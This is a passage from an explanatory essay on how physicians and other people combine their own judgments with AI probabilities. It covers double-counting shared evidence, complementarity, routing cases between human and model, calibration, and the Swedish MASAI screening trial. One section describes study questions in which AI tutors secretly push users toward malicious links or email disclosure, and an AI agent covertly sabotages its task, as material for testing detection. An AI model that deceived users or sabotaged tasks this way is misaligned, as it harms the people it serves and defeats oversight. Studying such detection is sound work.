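| The model's number, treated as separate evidence | Share of assessments | Change in average error when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and isn't too strong | 25% | −0.095 |
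| Points the right way but is too strong | 52% | +0.032 |
| Points the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The probabilities made radiologists more accurate only in the first group. A version of the formula with signal dependence neglect also fitted their answers much better than versions without it, and only that version reproduced the harm from middling probabilities. When the model was confident that nothing was there, radiologists revised downward and became more accurate. The simpler explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists report whichever number is higher because they are afraid of missing something, can't explain this.

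The radiologists had been told that the model used only the X-ray, and had to answer a question about this correctly before starting. They also saw fifty examples of its output. So telling a physician which inputs a model uses probably isn't enough, although participants who predicted product demand did benefit from that information.

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker, because the estimate of 0.26 assumes that the radiologists' own probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers corrected those probabilities for calibration before estimating the weights, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 on the model and 0.64 on the radiologist. Signal dependence neglect still fitted best by a wide margin. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* is therefore better evidence that professionals double-count shared information than that they undervalue the model.

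In an interview in Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, co-author Alex Moehring contrasts the radiologists with fact-checkers in another experiment, who mainly overrated their own information. He attributes the radiologists' weak response "almost entirely" to neglect of the AI. The recalibrated weights make that contrast less clear, but *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations.

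Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities better, or training models to focus on information that people overlook. Another remedy is to assign most cases to either the radiologist or the model, so that nobody has to combine the numbers.

### Which radiologists gained, and whether practice helps

The average also hides differences between radiologists, 48% of whom became more accurate with the model's probabilities. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using 15 findings and counting an answer as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the expert panel's. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the model. (The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because most patients didn't have most of the findings.)

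Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in this kind of calibration. That fits the idea that people use advice better when they know how reliable they are themselves, but the result wasn't statistically significant in several of Martin's checks. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had studied 140 of the radiologists and found that unaided accuracy alone didn't reliably predict who would benefit.

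Radiologists might also learn to use a model if they work with it for longer than an experiment allows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half.

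This shows that reliance can change a great deal with experience, but the radiologists didn't necessarily get better at telling good flags from bad ones. They could have reached 12% by deferring more often. Patient mortality didn't change.

### When too little trust is protective

Someone who double-counts the evidence they share with the model may be better off giving the model too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats each side's evidence as a collection of cues, some of them shared. It gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who adds the model's evidence to their own, based on how much the cues overlap and how much weight the person gives the model.

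Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, and an AI that uses only cues the person already has is right 65% of the time. If the person treats the AI's report as separate evidence and gives it full weight, their accuracy falls to 73.8%. With a weight of 0.285, it falls to 74.8%. Because the AI adds no new information, ignoring it would keep the person's accuracy at 75%.

Now suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person already has 60% of its cues. The person reaches 79.4% accuracy with full weight and 77.5% with the low weight, so undertrust lowers accuracy by 1.9 points. Letting the AI decide alone would give 80%. Training a hospital's physicians to trust a model more could therefore make them more or less accurate, depending on how good the model is and how much of its evidence they already have.

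The weight of 0.285 comes from an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. It is close to the radiologists' 0.26, although the tasks have little in common. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. According to Kong and colleagues' simulation, fully calibrated trust would have added another 2.6 points with the stronger of the two models and almost nothing with the weaker one.

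According to an earlier paper by the same six researchers, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), AI help does harm when the loss from misusing the AI's report exceeds the value of the new information in it. For someone who ignores overlap completely, even a weak AI helps if most of its evidence is new. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

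### Correcting and being corrected

You can check whether a team is using advice well without estimating any weights. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use only three verdicts per case, each either right or wrong: the person's initial verdict, the AI's, and the person's final verdict after seeing the AI's.

They define two conditions:

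- **Human correction:** when the person sticks to their own verdict against the AI's, the person is right more often than the AI.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the person switches to the AI's verdict, the AI is right more often than the person was.

Campagner and colleagues prove that if the person never abandons a verdict that the AI shares, the team achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. Compared with the AI alone, the team gains a correct answer each time the person rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time the person wrongly overrules it. Compared with the person alone, the team gains a correct answer from each good switch and loses one from each bad switch. To beat both, it needs more gains than losses in each comparison.

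People sometimes abandon a verdict they share with the model. A more general version of the theorem accounts for this by adding a gain to both comparisons when the abandoned verdict was wrong and a loss to both when it was right.

A clinic can't use the theorem to predict whether its team will achieve complementarity, because checking the conditions requires the team's final decisions and the true answers. If the team falls short, the clinic can use it to identify which kind of mistake was responsible.

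### A failure and a success

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical datasets. In one, radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans. In another, endoscopists watched colonoscopy videos and judged whether a growth was an adenoma, which can become cancerous.

| Initial verdict | AI's verdict | Final verdict | Knee MRI | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
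| wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |

The knee radiologists switched to the AI's answer rightly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, which met the condition for algorithmic correction. But they overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so human correction failed. Including the 12 cases in which they had agreed with the AI and then changed their answer, they finished with 15 more correct answers than they started with and 46 fewer than the AI. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the AI's was 80%, so the result was augmentation without complementarity.

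The endoscopists met both conditions. They rightly overruled the AI 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They switched to its answer 827 times when it was right and 540 times when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, while the AI's was 73%. They changed their minds much more often than the knee radiologists, usually for the better. They switched in 77% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 36% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The knee radiologists switched in only 16% and 9% of such cases, respectively.

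In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) studied endoscopists using an AI device that gave no reasons. It displayed only a verdict, such as "adenoma" or "no prediction", which could change as the video played, so a verdict that stayed the same may have looked more trustworthy. The endoscopists rated both their own confidence and the AI's, and the researchers concluded that they weighed the two case by case. The study took the correct answers from laboratory examination of the tissue, which is a firmer standard than an expert panel.

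Part of the improvement may have come from practice. All 21 endoscopists watched the 504 videos first without the AI's diagnoses and then, at least two weeks later, with them. No group watched twice without the AI, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the AI. The endoscopists also changed their answer 418 times when the AI's diagnosis matched their first one, which suggests that many of their answers changed for reasons unrelated to the AI's advice. In some of these cases, the endoscopist or the AI had probably been uncertain, if the table counts uncertainty as an error.

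### All seven data sets

Three of the seven teams achieved complementarity. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published counts, show how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its verdict.

| Task | Person first | AI | Final | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
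| Bleeding risk on bowel video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation on capsule video | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 34% | 22% |
| Colonoscopy | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 81% | 10% |

Human correction failed in all four unsuccessful teams, while algorithmic correction held in all seven teams. In the four that failed, people wrongly rejected the AI's advice far more often than they wrongly accepted it. The knee radiologists, for example, made 238 wrong rejections and 21 wrong acceptances. People in these teams needed to overrule the AI less often, or choose better when to do so. Campagner and colleagues call the failure of human correction a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They warn that people may come to rely on such an AI too much,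 although in these teams people more often relied on it too little.

The people were more accurate than the AI in all three successes and less accurate in all four failures, the same pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across many more experiments. Skill at choosing when to switch doesn't fully explain this pattern. The clinicians who looked for inflammation on capsule videos chose better than those who rated ulcerative colitis, following bad advice less often and good advice about as often. Even with its advice, they fell just short of their AI, which was harder to beat because it was more accurate than they were on their own.

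Campagner and colleagues suggest that human correction depends on metacognitive sensitivity, or how well a person's confidence discriminates between their right and wrong answers. A physician can have this sensitivity without being able to explain their verdicts. A clinic can measure it by recording the physician's confidence alongside each initial verdict.

These data sets are limited evidence about what would happen with our physician. The analysis reduces every judgment to right or wrong, so a physician who moved from 60% to 93% would look the same as one who stayed at 60%. The spinal X-ray team had the largest gain, but its 288 decisions concerned only 12 images. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four that failed to achieve complementarity. Researchers can choose which cases a simulated AI gets wrong, and a real model may get different ones wrong. Both teams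 that used a real AI achieved complementarity, but in both the people were already more accurate than the AI.

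## Dividing the cases between human and model

The knee radiologists would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer, while the endoscopists would have been less accurate. Both groups had to decide in each case whether to overrule the AI. A hospital can remove that choice by routing, which means sending each case to either the human or the model to decide alone.

People who favour routing argue that people combine judgments badly. Radiologists who saw a model's probabilities often counted the same shadow as evidence twice, once in their own reading and once in the model's probability, and most people move their estimates only part of the way toward good advice. Under routing, radiologists don't see the model's probabilities, so they can't misuse them. Routing also saves time, because physicians don't have to review the cases assigned to the model.

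By routing each case to one source, the team gives up whatever it could have learned from both together. Suppose the physician and the model each give a patient a 35% chance of an illness with a base rate of 20%. If their evidence is separate, the Bayesian formula gives 54%, so the patient is probably ill. A router has to pick one of the two 35% estimates, so it answers "well" either way. Even an imaginary router that always picks the right source when either is right would fail here. That router's accuracy is called the oracle ceiling, and no real router can exceed it.

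### Threshold rules and learning to defer

The simplest router uses a threshold. The clinic picks a confidence level, say 75%. It uses the model's verdict ("ill" or "well") when the model's confidence in that verdict is above this level, and sends all other patients to the physician.

Dividing cases between a human and a model grew out of selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. Algorithmic triage extended the idea by giving the declined cases to a person (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*).

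A threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for how accurate the person is. Suppose the model is right about 60% of rashes and 85% of chest pains, and its confidence matches these rates. The physician is right about 50% of rashes and 95% of chest pains. With a threshold of 75%, the physician gets the rashes and the model keeps the chest pains. For a hundred patients of each kind, this division produces 135 correct diagnoses. Either one alone would get 145, and the opposite division would produce 155.

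Learning to defer means training a model to decide which cases to pass to a person. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training the model together with its rule for passing cases on, so that the rule reflects the strengths and weaknesses of the person who receives them. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treated "give this case to the expert" as one more label the model could choose. With enough data, their training method leads to the best possible rule, which defers whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model.

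Such a rule needs past cases that include both the person's verdicts and the outcomes. Without them, a rule that switches between the physician and the model using only their numbers could do worse than either, according to the theorem by Peng and colleagues. The clinic has to measure how often people are right at each level of the model's confidence.

### Where people beat the model's own number

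Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this for fact-checking, and their August 2026 version extends the analysis to a much newer model. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database of about 42,000, 65% of them true, written from Wikipedia pages. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer afterwards.

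Each statement appeared beside a probability that it was true, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers calculated a raw score from the probabilities the model assigned to the words "true" and "false", then calibrated the score against the known answers.

The key quantity, *V*(*x*), is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see that the model's probability is *x*. The alternative is to use the model's answer alone. If *x* is above 50%, that answer is "true", which is right with probability *x*. Otherwise it is "false", which is right with probability 1 − *x*. The model's accuracy is therefore max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

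| Model's probability that the statement is true | People who saw it, *V*(*x*) | Model alone, max(*x*, 1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People who used the model's number perfectly would never do worse than the model, because they could always copy its verdict. These participants did worse than the model when the number was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was between those limits. Over all the statements, people with the model's help were right 73.5% of the time and the model alone 73.3%, even though each was clearly better on a different set of statements.

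Once we know *V*, we can predict how well any division of the work will do. Suppose the model puts 100 statements at 81% and another 100 at 50%. The model alone gets 81 + 50 = 131 right. People who see its numbers get 79 + 62 = 141. If the model decides the statements at 81% and people decide the others, the total is 81 + 62 = 143.

This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which other statements they receive or on whether "50%" is the model's number for this statement or an average over several.

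### Five ways to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues tested the predictions on new participants, who judged eight statements under each of five policies. When participants didn't see the model's number for a statement, they knew only what share of the statements in that group were true.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides below 33% and above 69%; people decide the rest and see its number | 75.1% | 74.9% |
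| Model decides below 40% and above 67%; people decide the rest without its number | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the model's number | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded numbers | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the model's number | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the model improved on the model alone by 1.6 percentage points, and on people who decided everything with the model's help by 2.6. Showing people the model's number for the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A small gain is expected, because the model had low confidence in its answers on those statements.

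Routing was also almost as accurate as combining the two judgments with a formula. The researchers fitted the best classifier they could to both the model's number and the participants' final probabilities, and it was right 75.3% of the time. Routing can lose useful evidence, as the example with two estimates of 35% shows, but it lost almost none in this task. When the model was confident, a participant's opinion rarely changed the best verdict.

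The best policy also saved participants time. Those who decided every statement with the model's number spent about 45 seconds on each. Letting the model decide the clear cases cut the average over all statements to about 20 seconds.

The predictions were furthest off for people working without the model's number, who did better than expected. The statements on which the model was confident were probably a little easier for people too, which slightly violates the assumption.

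A clinic planning a router should measure its physicians' accuracy under the arrangement it intends to use. For statements the model rated as likely false, participants who didn't see the model's number were right 61% of the time, while those who saw a rounded version of it were right 73% of the time. A router based on the 61% would give people too few of these statements if the clinic also showed them the number.

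The participants underreacted to the model mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of the 2.2 possible with perfect reasoning, while correcting their neglect of the model would have added 0.1.

The fact-checkers gave the model's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, using the same formula as for the radiologists, in which a perfect reasoner would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists had given the model's evidence far too little weight and their own almost the right amount. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. A hospital would need different training for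 each problem, but to route cases it only needs to know where the resulting accuracy falls below the model's.

### The same division with a stronger model

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. To see what a newer model would change, the researchers kept the measured *V* and, for a sample of 5,000 statements, replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. Sol gave its probabilities in words and could search the web.

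| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its number | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division, with its number shown to people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best division still sends people 139 of every 1,000 statements, but this yields only about three more correct answers than letting the model decide everything. Letting people decide everything would now lower accuracy by more than three percentage points, even if they could see the model's number.

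These are predictions, because nobody in the experiment worked with Sol. They could easily overestimate how well people would do, since a statement that is still hard for a model after a web search is probably harder for a person than one that was hard for GPT-4o working from memory. The 86.4% figure also understates Sol's accuracy. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that rate holds for the rest, Sol's true error rate is nearer 5% than 14%.

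The participants were ordinary adults, though, and specialists might do much better on the statements they receive. A physician's *V* for patients could be quite different, especially if the physician can see something that the model can't.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

An earlier test of routing had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model that used a search engine to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the model's confidence. About five human raters also checked each sentence, without help.

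The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences gained about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

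The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the 1.6-point gain is probably a little overstated. A range of other thresholds also beat the model, so the gain is unlikely to be pure luck. It may not carry over to a clinic, though, because the human judgments here were majority votes, and one physician is more like one rater.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters could see the search results and quotations that the model had found, but not its verdict or reasoning. Showing them its verdict and confidence made them rely on the model too much, and it was often wrong on these sentences. Even the evidence alone stopped helping once the raters had more practice.

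In May 2026, Xu and colleagues tried to repeat this success on a much wider range of tasks. Their 1,586 questions covered facts, long documents, difficult science, logic puzzles and detecting deception by an AI assistant. The model was GPT-5-mini, which was smaller than the strongest models of its time. They used 40% of the questions to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

The best routing rules were right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%. The difference is about four questions, and the study was far too small to detect a true difference of that size. The human majority was right 49.9% of the time. The rules left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the model.

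The humans were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy, so the actual routers achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

The two studies differ most in how people did when the model was unsure. Jain and colleagues' raters beat the model on its low-confidence sentences by almost 11 points. In the new study, the questions on which the model was least confident included 122 test questions. The human majority was right on 35.2% of these and the model on 37.7%. Questions that were hard for the model were usually hard for people too. The exception was a set of factual questions that people could look up. Routing raised accuracy on those from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as in the earlier study, though here it came from only three questions.

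Xu and colleagues also tried dividing individual questions. The model split each of its least certain questions into about nine subtasks, kept the ones it was confident about, and passed the rest to people. This helped when a question was a chain of separate facts to look up, but it failed on all 17 test questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided it into ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

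### Whether confidence shows who is right

A model that assigns 69% confidence to its answer to every question may be calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to send to people, because any threshold would send either every question or none.

Routing by confidence depends on the model being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and on Xu and colleagues' deception questions there was hardly any difference. On one set, which asked whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task, the model was right only 59% of the time but remained highly confident, so its mistakes would rarely have reached a person. Recalibration can't help, because it adjusts the confidence scores without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

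A confidence measure can also discriminate well between the model's right and wrong answers without making routing useful. On a mixed set of 191 questions, the model's best confidence measure had an AUROC of about 0.8, yet routing gained almost nothing. The measure shows where the model is likely to be wrong, but routing helps only on questions where the person is more likely than the model to be right.

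Suppose the model is 90% accurate on 70 patients and 50% accurate on another 30, and its confidence separates the two groups perfectly. Sending the 30 difficult patients to a physician gains four or five correct diagnoses if the physician is right about 65% of them, but loses three if the physician is right about only 40%, even though the model's confidence is the same in both cases.

A router may do better by using the type of case, as with the rashes and chest pains, instead of the model's confidence. In the factual questions, all 12 that only the humans got right needed a single lookup, such as finding an actor's oldest film. The model was better at questions that chained several facts together. In another set, where an AI tutor had a hidden goal, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering the user toward revealing an email address, while the model noticed technical threats,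 such as suspicious links. These patterns came from reading the disagreements afterwards, so they still need to be tested on new questions.

### When a calibrated number misleads its user

A physician who sees the model's confidence and decides when to follow the model is in effect the router. They will tend to trust the model more when its confidence is high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that this can lead to poor decisions even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

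Consider 200 patients in a made-up clinic. The physician is either worried or not, and the model gives each patient 30% or 70%.

| Physician | Model | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not worried | 30% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| not worried | 70% | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| worried | 30% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| worried | 70% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The model is calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of illness, 30 are ill, and of the 100 to whom it gives 70%, 70 are ill. The physician's worry is also informative, since 53% of the patients who worry the physician are ill, compared with 49% of the others. But among patients who worry the physician and to whom the model gives 70%, only 40% are ill. Perhaps a harmless condition both worries the physician and raises the model's estimate.

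The best policy is to treat a patient who worries the physician if the model gives 30% but not if it gives 70%. No sensible physician would do that without seeing this table. A policy of being more willing to treat as the physician's worry or the model's number rises leads to at most 148 correct decisions, compared with 152 for the best policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every such policy falls short of the best one.

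A property called human alignment rules it out. The model's confidence is perfectly aligned with the physician's if, whenever both are at least as confident of illness in patient group B as in group A, illness is at least as common in B. Human-aligned calibration means that the model's confidence is both calibrated and aligned in this way.

A clinic can achieve it by calibrating the model separately for each level of the physician's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the display would change from 30% to 60% for one group of patients who worry the physician and from 70% to 40% for the other. The physician doesn't have to explain the worry, but the clinic must record it before calculating the number to display. Like the output of a fitted formula, the displayed number then already includes the physician's impression, so a physician who raised the number because of the same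 worry would be counting that worry twice.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game played by 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards, guessed the colour of the picked card, and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess.

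For every probability the AI gave, half the piles were redder than that and half were less red by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated for everyone. The researchers varied how well the AI's probabilities aligned with the players' confidence by changing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, players saw too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's probability, and too many when it was less red.

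Players in the better aligned groups who first guessed wrong were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right guess (the colour that was more common in the pile). But those groups had also seen different cards, so the AI's number may not account for the whole difference.

A fourth group allowed a fairer comparison. It saw the same misleading cards as the least aligned group but received recalibrated AI numbers. Recalibration improved the final guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence of any improvement was weak for players who had started with the wrong guess. It had removed only part of the misalignment, so a better version might help more. The danger described by the theory is real, but the only direct test of the remedy so far found a small benefit.

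Alignment might also help people learn when to trust a model. Suppose a physician has four levels of confidence and the model gives one of twelve numbers. Without alignment, the physician may have to learn the right decision for each of the 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only one cut-off for each of their four confidence levels, and should treat when the model's number is above it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this limits a learner's losses along the way, if they find out the true outcome after every decision.

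### What the AI decided in Swedish breast screening

The largest real test of a divided workload is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the country's normal practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara.

*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the system searches each view of the breast for suspicious areas, gives them raw scores, and converts the highest one into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. About a tenth of examinations receive each score.

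According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those it scored 10 went to two. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the system could highlight suspicious areas for them.

If a tenth of mammograms get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the actual reduction in the trial was 44%, and that detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it.

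A higher detection rate could partly reflect cancers that would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which include the ones that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The difference could be chance, but the result was enough to show that the new arrangement was no worse. Screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and false alarms were no more common.

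This is strong evidence that a model's score can direct human effort. The trial had no group in which a model decided the easy cases alone, so it isn't evidence for letting a model do that. It also can't separate the benefit of dividing the workload from the benefit of the highlighted areas, since the same women got both.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, separated routing from advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first impressions. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement takes more human work than MASAI's.

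### Separate roles for doctors and AI

In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue that hospitals should stop asking radiologists and AI to do the same job together. Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", in an article from the journal's publisher, RSNA (*Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, 2025).

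They propose three arrangements. In an AI-first sequence, the AI does preparatory work, such as summarising the patient's record, before the radiologist interprets the images. In a doctor-first sequence, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, then the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In case allocation, some cases go to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone, and the rest to both.

The two sequences divide the work within a case. They would suit a physician with a hunch, who still makes the diagnosis and never has to weigh 60% against 70%. But they discard the model's 70%, which is a drawback if the model is the better diagnostician. Case allocation is ordinary routing, except that someone still has to combine the two judgments in cases that go to both.

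Rajpurkar and Topol propose testing this in pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. They are right that radiologists are bad at combining bare probabilities with their own judgment, but a hospital would still have to decide which cases the AI should handle alone, and it would need the same kind of record as any other router.

In one of their examples, which goes further than the Swedish trial, an AI could clear normal screening results by itself and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. Nobody would look at the cleared images or have a hunch about them. In the experiments with half-second glimpses, radiologists' impressions weakly predicted cancers that were not yet visible, and this arrangement would lose that information for every woman the AI cleared. A hospital could estimate the loss by sending a random sample of cleared cases to radiologists,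 recording their impressions, and tracking which of the women later developed cancer.

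## Insisting on reasons before combining

Some people would refuse to combine the physician's 60% with the model's 70% until either the physician can explain the 60% or someone can explain the 70%. Reasons can help with problems that records leave unsolved, though insisting on them may seem needlessly strict, since a clinic with good records can learn a lot from the two numbers alone.

Reasons could show whether the physician's and the model's numbers both reflect our patient's anaemia. The patient's probability of illness could be anywhere from 70% to 93%, depending on how much evidence the two share. Without reasons, even trained radiologists often counted shared evidence twice.

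Reasons can also expose a mistake about one patient. Suppose a mix-up gives the model another patient's lab results in one case in fifty. The model's 70% can still be calibrated, because its record includes the mix-ups. The physician can't tell from that record whether today's patient is affected, but a list of the model's inputs might reveal it. If the list includes a positive pregnancy test and the patient is an elderly man, the physician can safely ignore the 70%.

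Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) notes that professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, and argues that this becomes ethically strained when they can't question the AI's output. Naming a responsible person doesn't by itself protect the patient. The article describes a study in which expert pathologists working under time pressure sometimes abandoned their own correct assessments because of an AI's incorrect ones.

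### Disagreeing with an opaque model

Philosophers often compare this situation to peer disagreement, in which two equally competent people answer the same question differently. *The Deception of Certainty* takes this definition from Grote and Berens, who asked in 2020 how much weight a clinician should give an algorithm's diagnosis.

Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that an opaque model can't be a physician's peer in the way another doctor can. When two doctors disagree, each should take the other's view as seriously as their own, and they can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A model's output depends only on its data, so the physician's reasons can't change it. The physician has to treat the output as evidence, can't challenge it, and has to justify any decision to depart from it.

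Kempt and Nagel don't think a good track record solves this problem, because it is a general argument that doesn't apply to a specific disagreement. That seems too strong. If the clinic has recorded who was right in past disagreements between this physician and this model, the record is relevant to the next one, though it can't show whether that one is an exception.

Kempt and Nagel also describe a physician who asks a human colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow the physician simply to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. They may be right about responsibility, but the physician would be foolish to ignore the disagreement. An unexplained opinion from a good source is still a reason to be less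 confident and to look again.

Their own proposal, the "rule of disagreement", allows for this. It requires a second physician's opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's, and no further step if the two agree.

In the knee MRI data from the previous studies of advice, the radiologists' first verdict differed from the AI's in 507 of 1,548 cases, so the rule would have required a second radiologist in about a third of cases. Those 507 cases include 284 of the radiologists' 367 initial mistakes. The other 83 mistakes would have gone unchecked because the AI was wrong too.

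The rule is a reasonable way to decide who gets a second opinion, but it doesn't account for shared evidence. The physician's 60% and the model's 70% both point to illness, so the rule would treat the model as confirming the physician, even if both numbers were based on the same anaemia. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand reply to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so agreement with the AI would need justification as well as disagreement.

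Physicians may also look at the AI's answer first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, suggest that software that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis could prevent this. Such software would be especially useful for gut estimates, because the physician can't defend them by pointing to what they noticed before seeing the AI's answer.

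The rule also works less well for hunches because it relies on the two physicians exchanging reasons, and the first has none to give. The second can examine the patient and form an independent opinion, but the clinic then has three opinions to combine instead of two.

### A track record in place of reasons

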